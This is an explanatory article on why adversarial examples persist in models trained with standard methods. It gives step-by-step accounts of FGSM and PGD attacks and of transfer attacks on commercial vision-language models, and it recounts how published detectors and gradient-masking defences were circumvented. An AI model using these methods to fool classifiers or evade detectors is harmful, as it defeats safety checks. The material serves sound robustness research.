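# Why adversarial examples persist in large AI models trained with standard methods

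## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model err, without changing the input's true meaning. In the usual example, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog but calls the altered copy a truck, although a person sees the same dog in both. Researchers showed in 2013 that neural networks have this weakness, and models trained by standard methods still have it in late 2026.

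Adversarial examples are a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in that field from 2021 to July 2024. The interest extends beyond security. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that an attacker's search also exposes rare failures that random testing would miss, and that the performance gap between people and machines is far wider on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones.

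### From training a model to fooling it

A classifier takes an input, such as the list of numbers that makes up an image, and returns a score for each possible answer. The answer with the highest score is its prediction. The scores depend on the model's weights, adjustable numbers of which a large model has billions. A loss is a number that measures how far the scores are from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that might be adjusted, giving the rate at which the loss would rise or fall as that number changes. Training uses the slopes for the weights to adjust them in small steps that lower the loss, over very many examples.

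The same calculation also gives slopes for the pixels. Lecture notes from MIT compare training a model with attacking one. In training, the data stay fixed and the weights θ change to make loss(θ, x, y) small, where x is the input and y its correct answer. In an attack, θ stays fixed and the attacker looks for a change δ to the input that makes loss(θ, x + δ, y) large.

The formal definition adds a limit on δ. In the version that Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use, p(c | x) is the probability that the model assigns to answer c, and an attack on x succeeds if it finds a δ such that

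argmax_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The left-hand condition means the model's top answer is now wrong. The right-hand condition means the change is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The double bars denote the size of the change, which can be measured in several ways. The most common measure, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number in the image. Another, ℓ2, is ordinary straight-line distance.

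Nothing in the formula refers to what a person sees. Researchers pick ε so that every image within the budget should keep its true label, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Researchers therefore assume, when they choose ε, that the image's meaning has not changed, and nobody checks this image by image.

### What the budgets mean for a pixel

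A digital image normally stores each pixel as three brightness values (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8, about 3.1% of the full scale, so a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. The range is 124 to 132 under 4/255 (about 1.6%) and 112 to 144 under 16/255 (about 6.3%). All the values can change at once, each in its own direction, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs.

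People can sometimes see these changes, so calling them invisible is too strong, certainly for 16/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a user study in which volunteers compared face photographs with altered copies. They picked out the altered one 88% of the time at 16/255 and 61% at 8/255, but were wrong more often than right at 4/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people after showing them examples of altered pictures. Most noticed changes of 4/255 in photographs of birds, and over 80% noticed 8/255. However, when Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed altered and clean pictures in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, viewers identified only 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255.

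Some of this disagreement comes from the pictures and the instructions, and some from the attacks themselves. Zhao and colleagues also showed people the output of four attacks, all at 16/255, and asked them to pick the half that looked most altered. Viewers picked 84% of the images from one attack and 30% of those from another. The budget caps the change to each value, but the pattern of changes also affects how visible they are. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses a learned measure of visual difference instead of human viewers. Changes of 8/255 scored 0.067 on average, close to the 0.074 from cropping two pixels and resizing, and well above the 0.006 of a high-quality JPEG copy. On the same measure, *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-made pictures, reports 0.09 at 8/255 and 0.24 at 16/255, and it declines to call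 any of its changes imperceptible.

Occasionally an attack puts an image's original label in doubt. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes changes within 8/255 that made both people and the attacked model see a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Benchmarks would wrongly count these as model errors. These cases come from a model built to resist attack, though, and ordinary models fail under much smaller changes. In the bird experiments just mentioned, a classifier with standard training got 73.7% of unaltered photographs right, but only 0.15% after changes of 1/255, which the survey's participants were poor at spotting.

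### What counts as standard training

Standard training fits a model to ordinary data, without adding attacked inputs. It minimizes the average of L(f(x), y), where f is the model, L the loss, x an input and y its correct answer. Adversarial training instead minimizes the average of the maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all perturbations δ within the budget. In practice, the trainer attacks each example again at every step and trains the model to answer the attacked version correctly.

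Standard training for an image classifier uses labeled pictures. It can also use random crops and mirror images of them, since nobody selects these to fool the model. CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders, learns from images and their captions. One encoder turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding), the other does the same for text, and training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together. To use CLIP as a classifier, one compares an image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text. A chat model is a language model trained further on sample conversations and on human preferences between answers. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, usually combine a vision encoder with a language model, and the combination is trained on images with text.

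Anyone can look up which of these steps the makers of an open research model took. Commercial developers seldom disclose whether they train against attacked images, and they disclose little about much simpler things. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies each year on what they disclose, reports that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and computing power among the most opaque areas. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. The index's web edition, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as earning no points for information about the model itself, including its size and architecture.

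For closed models, "standard training" is an inference from common practice and from how the models behave under attack. If an attack nearly always succeeds, the developer has probably not trained effectively against that kind of attack. Frequent failure is harder to interpret, because the cause might equally be a defence or a vision encoder that differs from the ones used to develop the attack.

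### What the attacker wants and knows

Robustness is defined relative to a particular attacker. Carlini and colleagues call the description of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge a threat model. The capability is usually a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. The goal is either untargeted, where any wrong answer will do, or targeted, where the model must give a specific wrong answer the attacker has chosen. Targeted attacks are harder because only one answer counts as success, while an untargeted attack on a model with a thousand classes can use any of the 999 wrong ones.

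A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can do neither, but may send the target many queries and learn from its scores or just its answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. A black-box attacker can also use a transfer attack, which needs no feedback from the target. The attacker builds the altered input on an open model, called the surrogate, and then tries it on the target. This often works, and nearly everything known about how altered images affect closed commercial models comes from such attacks.

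*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such attacks to be of very limited use. Their reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system and keep only a replaceable key secret. A defence can also scramble the gradients that a standard attack relies on, which makes the attack fail without removing any adversarial examples.

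The same paper concedes that ℓ∞ and similar budgets describe few real attackers, who have no reason to limit how much they change a pixel's brightness. It defends these budgets on the grounds that a model which fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. However, good results within a budget do not show that a model is safe outside it.

### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

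Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right for every δ within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard (a class of problems with no known efficient solution) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore estimate it by running attacks and counting the inputs on which all of them fail.

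If an attack finds a δ that works, anyone can confirm the error by running the model on x + δ, but if it finds nothing, a better attack might still succeed. If attacks fail on 600 of 1,000 images, the true robust accuracy is therefore at most 60%, and new attacks can only lower that bound. Stronger attacks give a tighter upper bound, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes. Careful evaluations therefore use several attacks and count the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking, works this way. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound by proving that no δ works for a given input, but they often understate the true robust accuracy by a wide margin.

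The bird paper also reports CIFAR-10 results that show how much accuracy depends on ε. All figures are percentages of test images that a small network (ResNet-18) classified correctly.

| Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.67 | 39.15 | 6.46 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 74.39 | 68.33 | 62.14 | 49.59 | 28.40 |

The standard network in the upper row has a robust accuracy of 39% at one budget and zero at another, so a robust accuracy figure means very little unless its budget is also given.

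### Why success rates from different studies do not compare

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. If an untargeted attack is tried only on inputs that the model originally got right, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. The standard network above had 91.67% accuracy before the attack and 39.15% after it at 1/255, which corresponds to a success rate of about 57%. Some studies also count attempts on inputs that the model already had wrong, which by itself changes the result.

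When models answer in sentences, researchers must also decide what counts as a successful attack. Zhao and colleagues tried to make commercial vision-language models describe a different picture from the one shown, and had another language model judge whether the description was close enough to the intended one. Against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the attack succeeded in 13% of attempts at 4/255, 44% at 8/255 and 68% at 16/255. They also scored the 16/255 test by keywords that people had written for the intended picture. The success rate was 79% when at least a quarter of the keywords had to match, 56% when at least half did, and 21% when all did. The 68% figure is also uncertain, because the main comparison in the same paper, also at 16/255 and with 100 pairs of pictures, gives 60%, and a larger run with 1,000 pairs gives 53%.

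A reader who saw the 13% in one article and the 79% in another might wrongly conclude that the model had become much weaker or the attack much stronger. Comparisons can also mislead when studies measure the size of a change differently. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench sets for the same pictures. Results can be compared safely within one study, or between studies that share the attacker's goal and knowledge, the budget and the scoring rule.

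### Neighbouring problems

Noise, blur and bad weather also make classifiers fail, but usually nobody chooses them to do harm. RobustBench tests them separately and averages accuracy over many kinds and strengths of corruption, whereas robust accuracy measures the worst case. A system can do very well on average and still fail in the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a competent attacker might find it directly. Blur can also be deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues describe how the makers of fraudulent web pages got past a commercial detector by cropping, masking and blurring images. NIST's broad definition covers such cases because it sets no limit on the size of the change. Most of them fall outside the narrower definition used here, which requires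 a small change that preserves the meaning.

Poisoning changes what a model learns by altering its training data, whereas an adversarial example alters only the input to a trained model.

The definition needs more care for text than for images, because words can't be adjusted in tiny steps like pixel brightness, and swapping one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. An altered text counts as an adversarial example only if its correct answer stays the same, as with a misspelling or a close synonym. For example, a typing error in a film review is an adversarial example if it changes a classifier's verdict from "negative" to "positive". Prompts that use arguments to change a model's answer, or that insert instructions (prompt injection), don't count because they add content that any reader would notice. A sentence in the review telling the model to answer "positive" falls into this second group.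 Attempts to get around a model's safety refusals are a separate subject.

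## 2013 to 2016: standard training is found to produce adversarial examples

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first research on attacks against learning systems to 2004, before they became associated with deep networks. In that early work, a few well-chosen wording changes got spam emails past simple filters, and attacks on malware detectors soon followed. Researchers studying deep networks for vision discovered the problem independently and by accident.

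### The discovery

In 2013 Christian Szegedy of Google and his co-authors were studying what image classifiers learn. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a different answer. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected this to alter the background or the shape of the object, but the altered pictures looked almost identical to the originals. They called such pictures adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013).

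Their attack was white-box and targeted. For a picture x and a chosen wrong answer t, they searched for the change δ that minimized

c · ‖δ‖ + loss(θ, x + δ, t)

while keeping every pixel value within its normal range. The first part grows with the size of the change, and the second falls as the network becomes surer of t. They adjusted the constant c to find a change that was as small as possible but still produced the answer t.

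The attack succeeded on every network and every picture they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, label photographs of quite different things as "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 255. They also compared attacked pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with digits covered in random noise about sixteen times as strong as the attack's changes. Accuracy was zero on the attacked digits but 51% on the noisy ones, even though the noise left them hardly readable.

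To test whether each training run leaves a network with its own accidental weak spots, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training pictures into two halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third on the other. Then they altered test digits to fool the first network and tested the other two on them. The table gives the error rates. All three networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits.

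| Change to the digits (average size) | Different shape, same training half | Same shape, other training half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful attack (0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same attack, enlarged (0.1) | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise (0.1) | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes rarely fooled the network trained on different images, so the evidence for a shared flaw comes mostly from the enlarged changes. That evidence is hard to dismiss because random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Overfitting to one set of images therefore could not fully explain the errors.

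Simple linear classifiers had the same weakness, so depth was not the cause either. Keeping the weights of one such classifier very small increased the change an attacker needed from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the error on ordinary digits from 7.4% to 20%. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets that are too improbable to turn up in a test set, but so densely scattered that nearly every picture has one close by.

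### The fast gradient sign method

The 2013 attack was slow, because it had to solve an optimization problem for every picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single formula:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓ loss is the gradient with respect to the picture, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. After one gradient calculation, the attack raises each value by ε if raising it would increase the loss and lowers it by ε if lowering it would. If the loss changed in a straight line, its total rise would be the sum of each slope times the change to its value, so moving every value in these directions by the full ε allowed would increase the loss the most.

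On MNIST, a network with standard training misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness scale, or about 64 of 255 steps. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this limit by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white. Much smaller changes worked on photographs, and in their best-known demonstration, a change of about one step altered the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier.

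*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) also tested whether adversarial examples occur only in tiny pockets of the input space. It changed an image of a digit by increasing amounts in the attack direction and recorded the network's output at each step. The output stayed wrong over long stretches, which suggests that the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) later showed an extreme case, in which a single small pattern fooled a network on most natural images and also worked well against other networks.

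### A worked example with a linear score

Random noise also changes every pixel, so it may seem odd that it does so little harm. The simplest model that shows the difference computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear model gives every input a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each input by up to 8/255. The attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so each change moves the score in the same direction by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.00031. Together, the 3,072 changes move the score by about 0.96.

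If each input instead moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical net change grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and here it is √3072 × 0.00031, or about 0.017. The gap between random and adversarial changes is wider for an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values.

| | 3,072 inputs | 150,528 inputs |
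|---|---|---|
| Aligned change of 8/255 | 0.96 | 47 |
| Random change of 8/255 (typical) | 0.017 | 0.12 |
| Ratio | 55 | 388 |

Suppose the model answers "dog" whenever the score is above zero, and the small picture scores 0.5. An aligned change of just over 4/255 would change the answer. Random changes would have to move each value by about 230 of the 255 brightness steps to have a typical effect of 0.5, which would destroy the picture. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail under an attack that is hard to see.

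A larger model would probably have smaller weights, which would shrink both effects without changing their ratio. Unequal weights would lower the ratio somewhat, since it cannot exceed the square root for changes of this kind.

The arithmetic for linear models turned out to be a good guide to deep networks, even though deep networks are not linear. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than attacks by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of input values. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this result to any classifier whose boundaries between classes are almost flat near the input image. For VGG-F, an ImageNet network, the factor is about 400.

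They also tested a partly random attack, in which the attacker may use only a randomly chosen 1% of the independent directions in which a picture can change. The theory predicts that the attacker then needs changes ten times as large as with a free choice of directions. Measurements on two ImageNet networks were within 4% of that prediction on average, so even a mostly random attack can succeed with small changes.

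For the same reason, training with random noise gives a model little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits with two kinds of noise. Under attack, these networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. The researchers also argued that linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks, a theory that others later disputed.

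### Repeating the step: projected gradient descent

The slopes at the original picture describe only its immediate surroundings. By the time every value has moved by ε, a deep network may have quite different slopes, and the single large step may have gone partly the wrong way. A stronger attack takes small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. If x_k is the picture after k steps and α is the step size, the rule is

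x_(k+1) = clip(x_k + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x_k, y)))

The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss for every value in the current picture.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring back any value that is now more than ε from where it started, or outside the range from 0 to 255.
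5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then check the model's answer.

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel value that starts at 128 reaches 136 after four upward steps. A fifth would take it to 138, so clipping returns it to 136. If the slope then changes sign, the next step takes it down to 134. The fast gradient sign method is the special case with one step of size ε from the original picture.

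Bringing the picture back within the budget is called projection, and the attack became known as projected gradient descent (PGD). It counts as descent because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. In earlier security research, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first published in 2013, used gradient steps and a projection to get malicious PDF files past detectors.

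Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the repeated attack to ImageNet, using ten steps of 1/255 when each pixel value could change by at most 8/255. They also printed attacked pictures and photographed the prints with a phone, and many of the photographs still fooled the classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better.

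A targeted version of the attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong answer instead of raising the loss for the right one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier with standard training and an accuracy of about 78% on unaltered images. They chose the answer to which the model assigned the lowest probability. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of its range, a single step reduced accuracy to 27.2%, and repeated steps reduced it to 1.8%.

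Repetition alone did not guarantee this. The untargeted version still left accuracy at 26.4% after the same number of rounds, which overestimates the model's robust accuracy by a factor of more than fourteen.

### Early hopes for a patch

Researchers disagreed about whether the flaw could be fixed. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained a second network to turn attacked MNIST digits back into the originals before classification, which removed at least 90% of the errors. But when they calculated gradients through both networks together, they could fool the combination with 40 to 60% of the distortion needed to fool the classifier alone.

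They concluded that adversarial examples are unavoidable in networks of this kind, and that the realistic aim is to make the smallest successful change more noticeable. Their method, which penalizes a network during training for being sensitive to small changes, raised the distortion an attack needed by between 8 and 27%, but attacks with that much distortion still succeeded every time.

Goodfellow and colleagues were more hopeful. They argued that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists attack, but that standard training does not require it to learn one. They therefore added newly generated adversarial digits throughout training, an early form of adversarial training, and the error rate under the fast gradient sign method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, the test used the same one-step attack as the training, and the network was still 81% confident on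 average when it was wrong. Other remedies did worse, including averaging the answers of twelve networks, which left an error rate of 91.1% when the attack took all twelve into account. Goodfellow and colleagues also allowed that models may be easy to mislead for the same reason that they are easy to train.

The most striking success of the period was defensive distillation, which trains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network assigns to each answer. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that the method cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. The gradients that attackers use also shrank by a factor of 10³⁰, so the attacks probably failed only because the gradients had become too small to follow. Other researchers soon got around the defence by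 calculating gradients on a surrogate model.

Malware researchers had already encountered this problem. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 the strongest attack Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov could devise got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Šrndić and Laskov attributed this low rate to the detector's nonlinearity, but attacks that followed the detector's gradient then defeated detectors of this type.

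### Does a larger model resist better?

Most of this evidence came from small networks and handwritten digits. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* includes an early test of whether a network's size affects its vulnerability on full-sized photographs. Kurakin and colleagues built versions of Inception v3 with between half and twice the usual number of filters in every convolutional layer. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the picture. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the widest model had about sixteen times as many weights as the narrowest.

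At each width they trained one model on unaltered pictures and another on a mixture of unaltered pictures and pictures altered by a one-step attack. Wider models were also more accurate on unaltered pictures. To allow for this, they divided each model's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unaltered pictures, so that a ratio of 1 would mean the attack did not reduce accuracy.

Without adversarial training, the ratio was highest at an intermediate width. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that models become more robust as they grow, until they are large enough to overfit in some respect. With adversarial training, the ratio under one-step attacks kept rising with width and came close to 1 at twice the normal width. Under repeated attacks, it also tended to rise with width but never came near 1.

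The peak is weak evidence that extra size does harm, because each width and type of training had only one model and chance differences between runs could have shifted the peak. Making the standard model deeper instead of wider slightly raised its accuracy under the one-step attack at 8/255, from 27.2% to 30.0%. Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks with standard training resisted one-step attacks better on small images. But one-step attacks are weak, and gains against them are little evidence of resistance to stronger attacks.

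Adversarial training gave little protection against the repeated attack. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, it raised the normal-sized model's accuracy from 27.2% to 74.5% under the one-step attack, but only from 1.8% to 3.0% under the repeated one. In another test, the one-step attack computed its changes from the correct label. The trained model scored higher on attacked pictures (88.7%) than on clean ones (76.6%), apparently because it had learned to identify the correct label from the pattern of the attack.

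Kurakin and colleagues still considered adversarial training the most secure defence then known, and recommended combining it with larger models. They were somewhat reassured that the repeated attacks transferred poorly. At 16/255, 56% of the one-step attacks that succeeded on one copy of Inception v3 also worked on a second, independently trained copy, compared with 13% for the repeated attack aimed at the least likely answer. They also tried training on repeated attacks, which did not make the models more robust, and suspected that much larger models might be needed.

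## From 2017: most defences are broken and adversarial training survives

Kurakin and colleagues had trained ImageNet models on iterative attacks and seen no gain in robustness. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues made the idea work on smaller images. Their version of adversarial training has outlasted nearly every other defence of its time.

### Training against the worst case

Earlier defences mostly answered a particular attack. Mądry and colleagues instead wrote down what a robust model should achieve, and looked for the weights θ that solve

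min over θ of the average, over all (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The trainer adjusts the model's weights (the outer minimum) to reduce the average loss under the worst perturbations an attacker could find within the budget (the inner maximum). A model that brought this average close to zero would have almost no adversarial examples within the budget.

The trainer approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues thought good enough because runs from many random starting points had ended with similar losses. PGD also still works as an attack. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled commercial vision-language models using nothing more elaborate than PGD run on open models.

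One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Move each picture to a random point within the budget around it.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run several steps of PGD on each picture to raise the loss.
4. Calculate the slopes of the loss for the weights, using the attacked pictures and the original labels.
5. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss.

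Changing the weights would also change the best attack, which step 4 does not account for. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily during training.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than standard training. Each attack step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. An update with ten attack steps therefore takes roughly eleven times as much computation as a standard one. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps for CIFAR-10 and forty for MNIST, so their updates took about eight and forty-one times as much.

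### First results and the loss of clean accuracy

The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 8/255.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 87.3% |
| PGD on a second, independently trained copy, then transferred | 64.2% |
| One-step attack | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The method did much better on MNIST, with 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, which could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness scale. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". They expected larger networks to improve it, because very small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer to every picture, even though they could learn the task from unaltered pictures. Training on one-step attacks at these budgets gave no resistance to PGD.

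With standard training, the same CIFAR-10 network got 95.2% of unaltered pictures right, so adversarial training raised its error rate on them from 4.8% to 12.7%. Researchers still disagree about whether robust models must lose accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, cites a theoretical analysis that found the trade-off inherent, as well as later researchers who claim to have reconciled robustness with accuracy. In its own comparison, the newest robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinary models than the early ones did, but the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

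The protection is also specific to the kind of change used in training. A network trained against small changes to every pixel is much less resistant to other kinds of change.

### Ten detectors

Other researchers tried to detect and reject attacked pictures instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded them all. Five made a white-box attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

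One of the detectors was an MNIST classifier with an eleventh possible answer, "adversarial", trained on attacked digits. It caught 98.5% of new attacks when the attacker did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the eleven-answer network directly, as they would any other classifier. They succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the unprotected network. An attacker who knew the method but had to train a separate copy of the network succeeded 98% of the time.

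Another detector relied on certain patterns that rarely occur in natural digits but are more common in attacked ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the edges of MNIST images, where pixels are almost always exactly zero until an attack makes them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. A third detector used the network's last hidden layer to score how typical an image was. On CIFAR-10, it rated the attacked copy as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

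These detectors had learned features specific to particular attacks or to one dataset. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak defences were not significantly harder to beat than the individual defences.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

Many defences failed because of what researchers call gradient masking. The model still has adversarial examples, but the slopes an attacker would follow to find them become useless.

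The linear model from the worked example above shows how easily this can happen. It has 3,072 inputs with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and it answers "dog" when the score is above zero. Suppose a picture scores 0.5, and a designer adds a final step that rounds the score to four decimal places. The answers stay practically the same, but an infinitely small change to the picture no longer changes the score, so every slope is zero. PGD then never moves, and the model would look perfectly robust in a test that used it.

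However, the aligned change of 8/255 still takes the score from 0.5 to about −0.46. To find it, an attacker can raise a single input by 8/255 and see whether the score rises from 0.5000 to 0.5003 or falls to 0.4997. This shows which way to change that input, and repeating the test for all 3,072 inputs gives the whole attack. The attack is even easier for someone who has the weights, because they can delete the rounding.

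*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar trick as a thought experiment and reports a published defence that did much the same by accident. The defence's last step calculated log(exp(y)), which equals y but made the slopes numerically unstable. Removing that step broke the defence.

### Nine defences, then thirteen more

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a closely related method.

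Some of the seven defences contained an operation without usable slopes, such as JPEG compression or rounding colours to fewer levels. The attackers ran that operation normally to get the model's answer, but calculated the slopes as if it left the picture unchanged. The operation's output resembles its input, so these approximate slopes were good enough for the attack to succeed after many steps. A refined version of the same method broke thermometer encoding, which replaces each brightness value with a row of on/off values.

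Other defences relied on randomness. One randomly resized and padded each picture, so that gradients calculated for one random choice were wrong for the next. Its designers dismissed an attack covering many such choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradients over many random choices, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

They also listed warning signs that a defence is masking its gradients. One sign is that one-step attacks do at least as well as multi-step attacks, or that an attacker without the weights does at least as well as one with them. Another is that random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. A third is that accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change a picture without limit. Mądry and colleagues had checked their own network for all of these signs.

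According to Tramèr and colleagues, designers tested almost no new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the picture alter which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its slope at any one point is useless to an attacker. The attackers recovered the general direction by averaging slopes over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture. This cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a reported 50% to 0.16%.

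Another defence rejected pictures whose scores changed too much when it added noise. Ordinary attacks produce either barely wrong answers, which noise easily changes, or suspiciously confident ones. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until its scores matched those of a real picture from another class, averaging over the noise. The defence caught none of these attacks. A third defence was so random that it misclassified unaltered pictures 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the model got it wrong.

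The table shows how wrong some reported figures were. All the figures are for changes of about 8/255. The last row comes from a later test by different researchers.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | After a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the picture first | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
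| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 44% |

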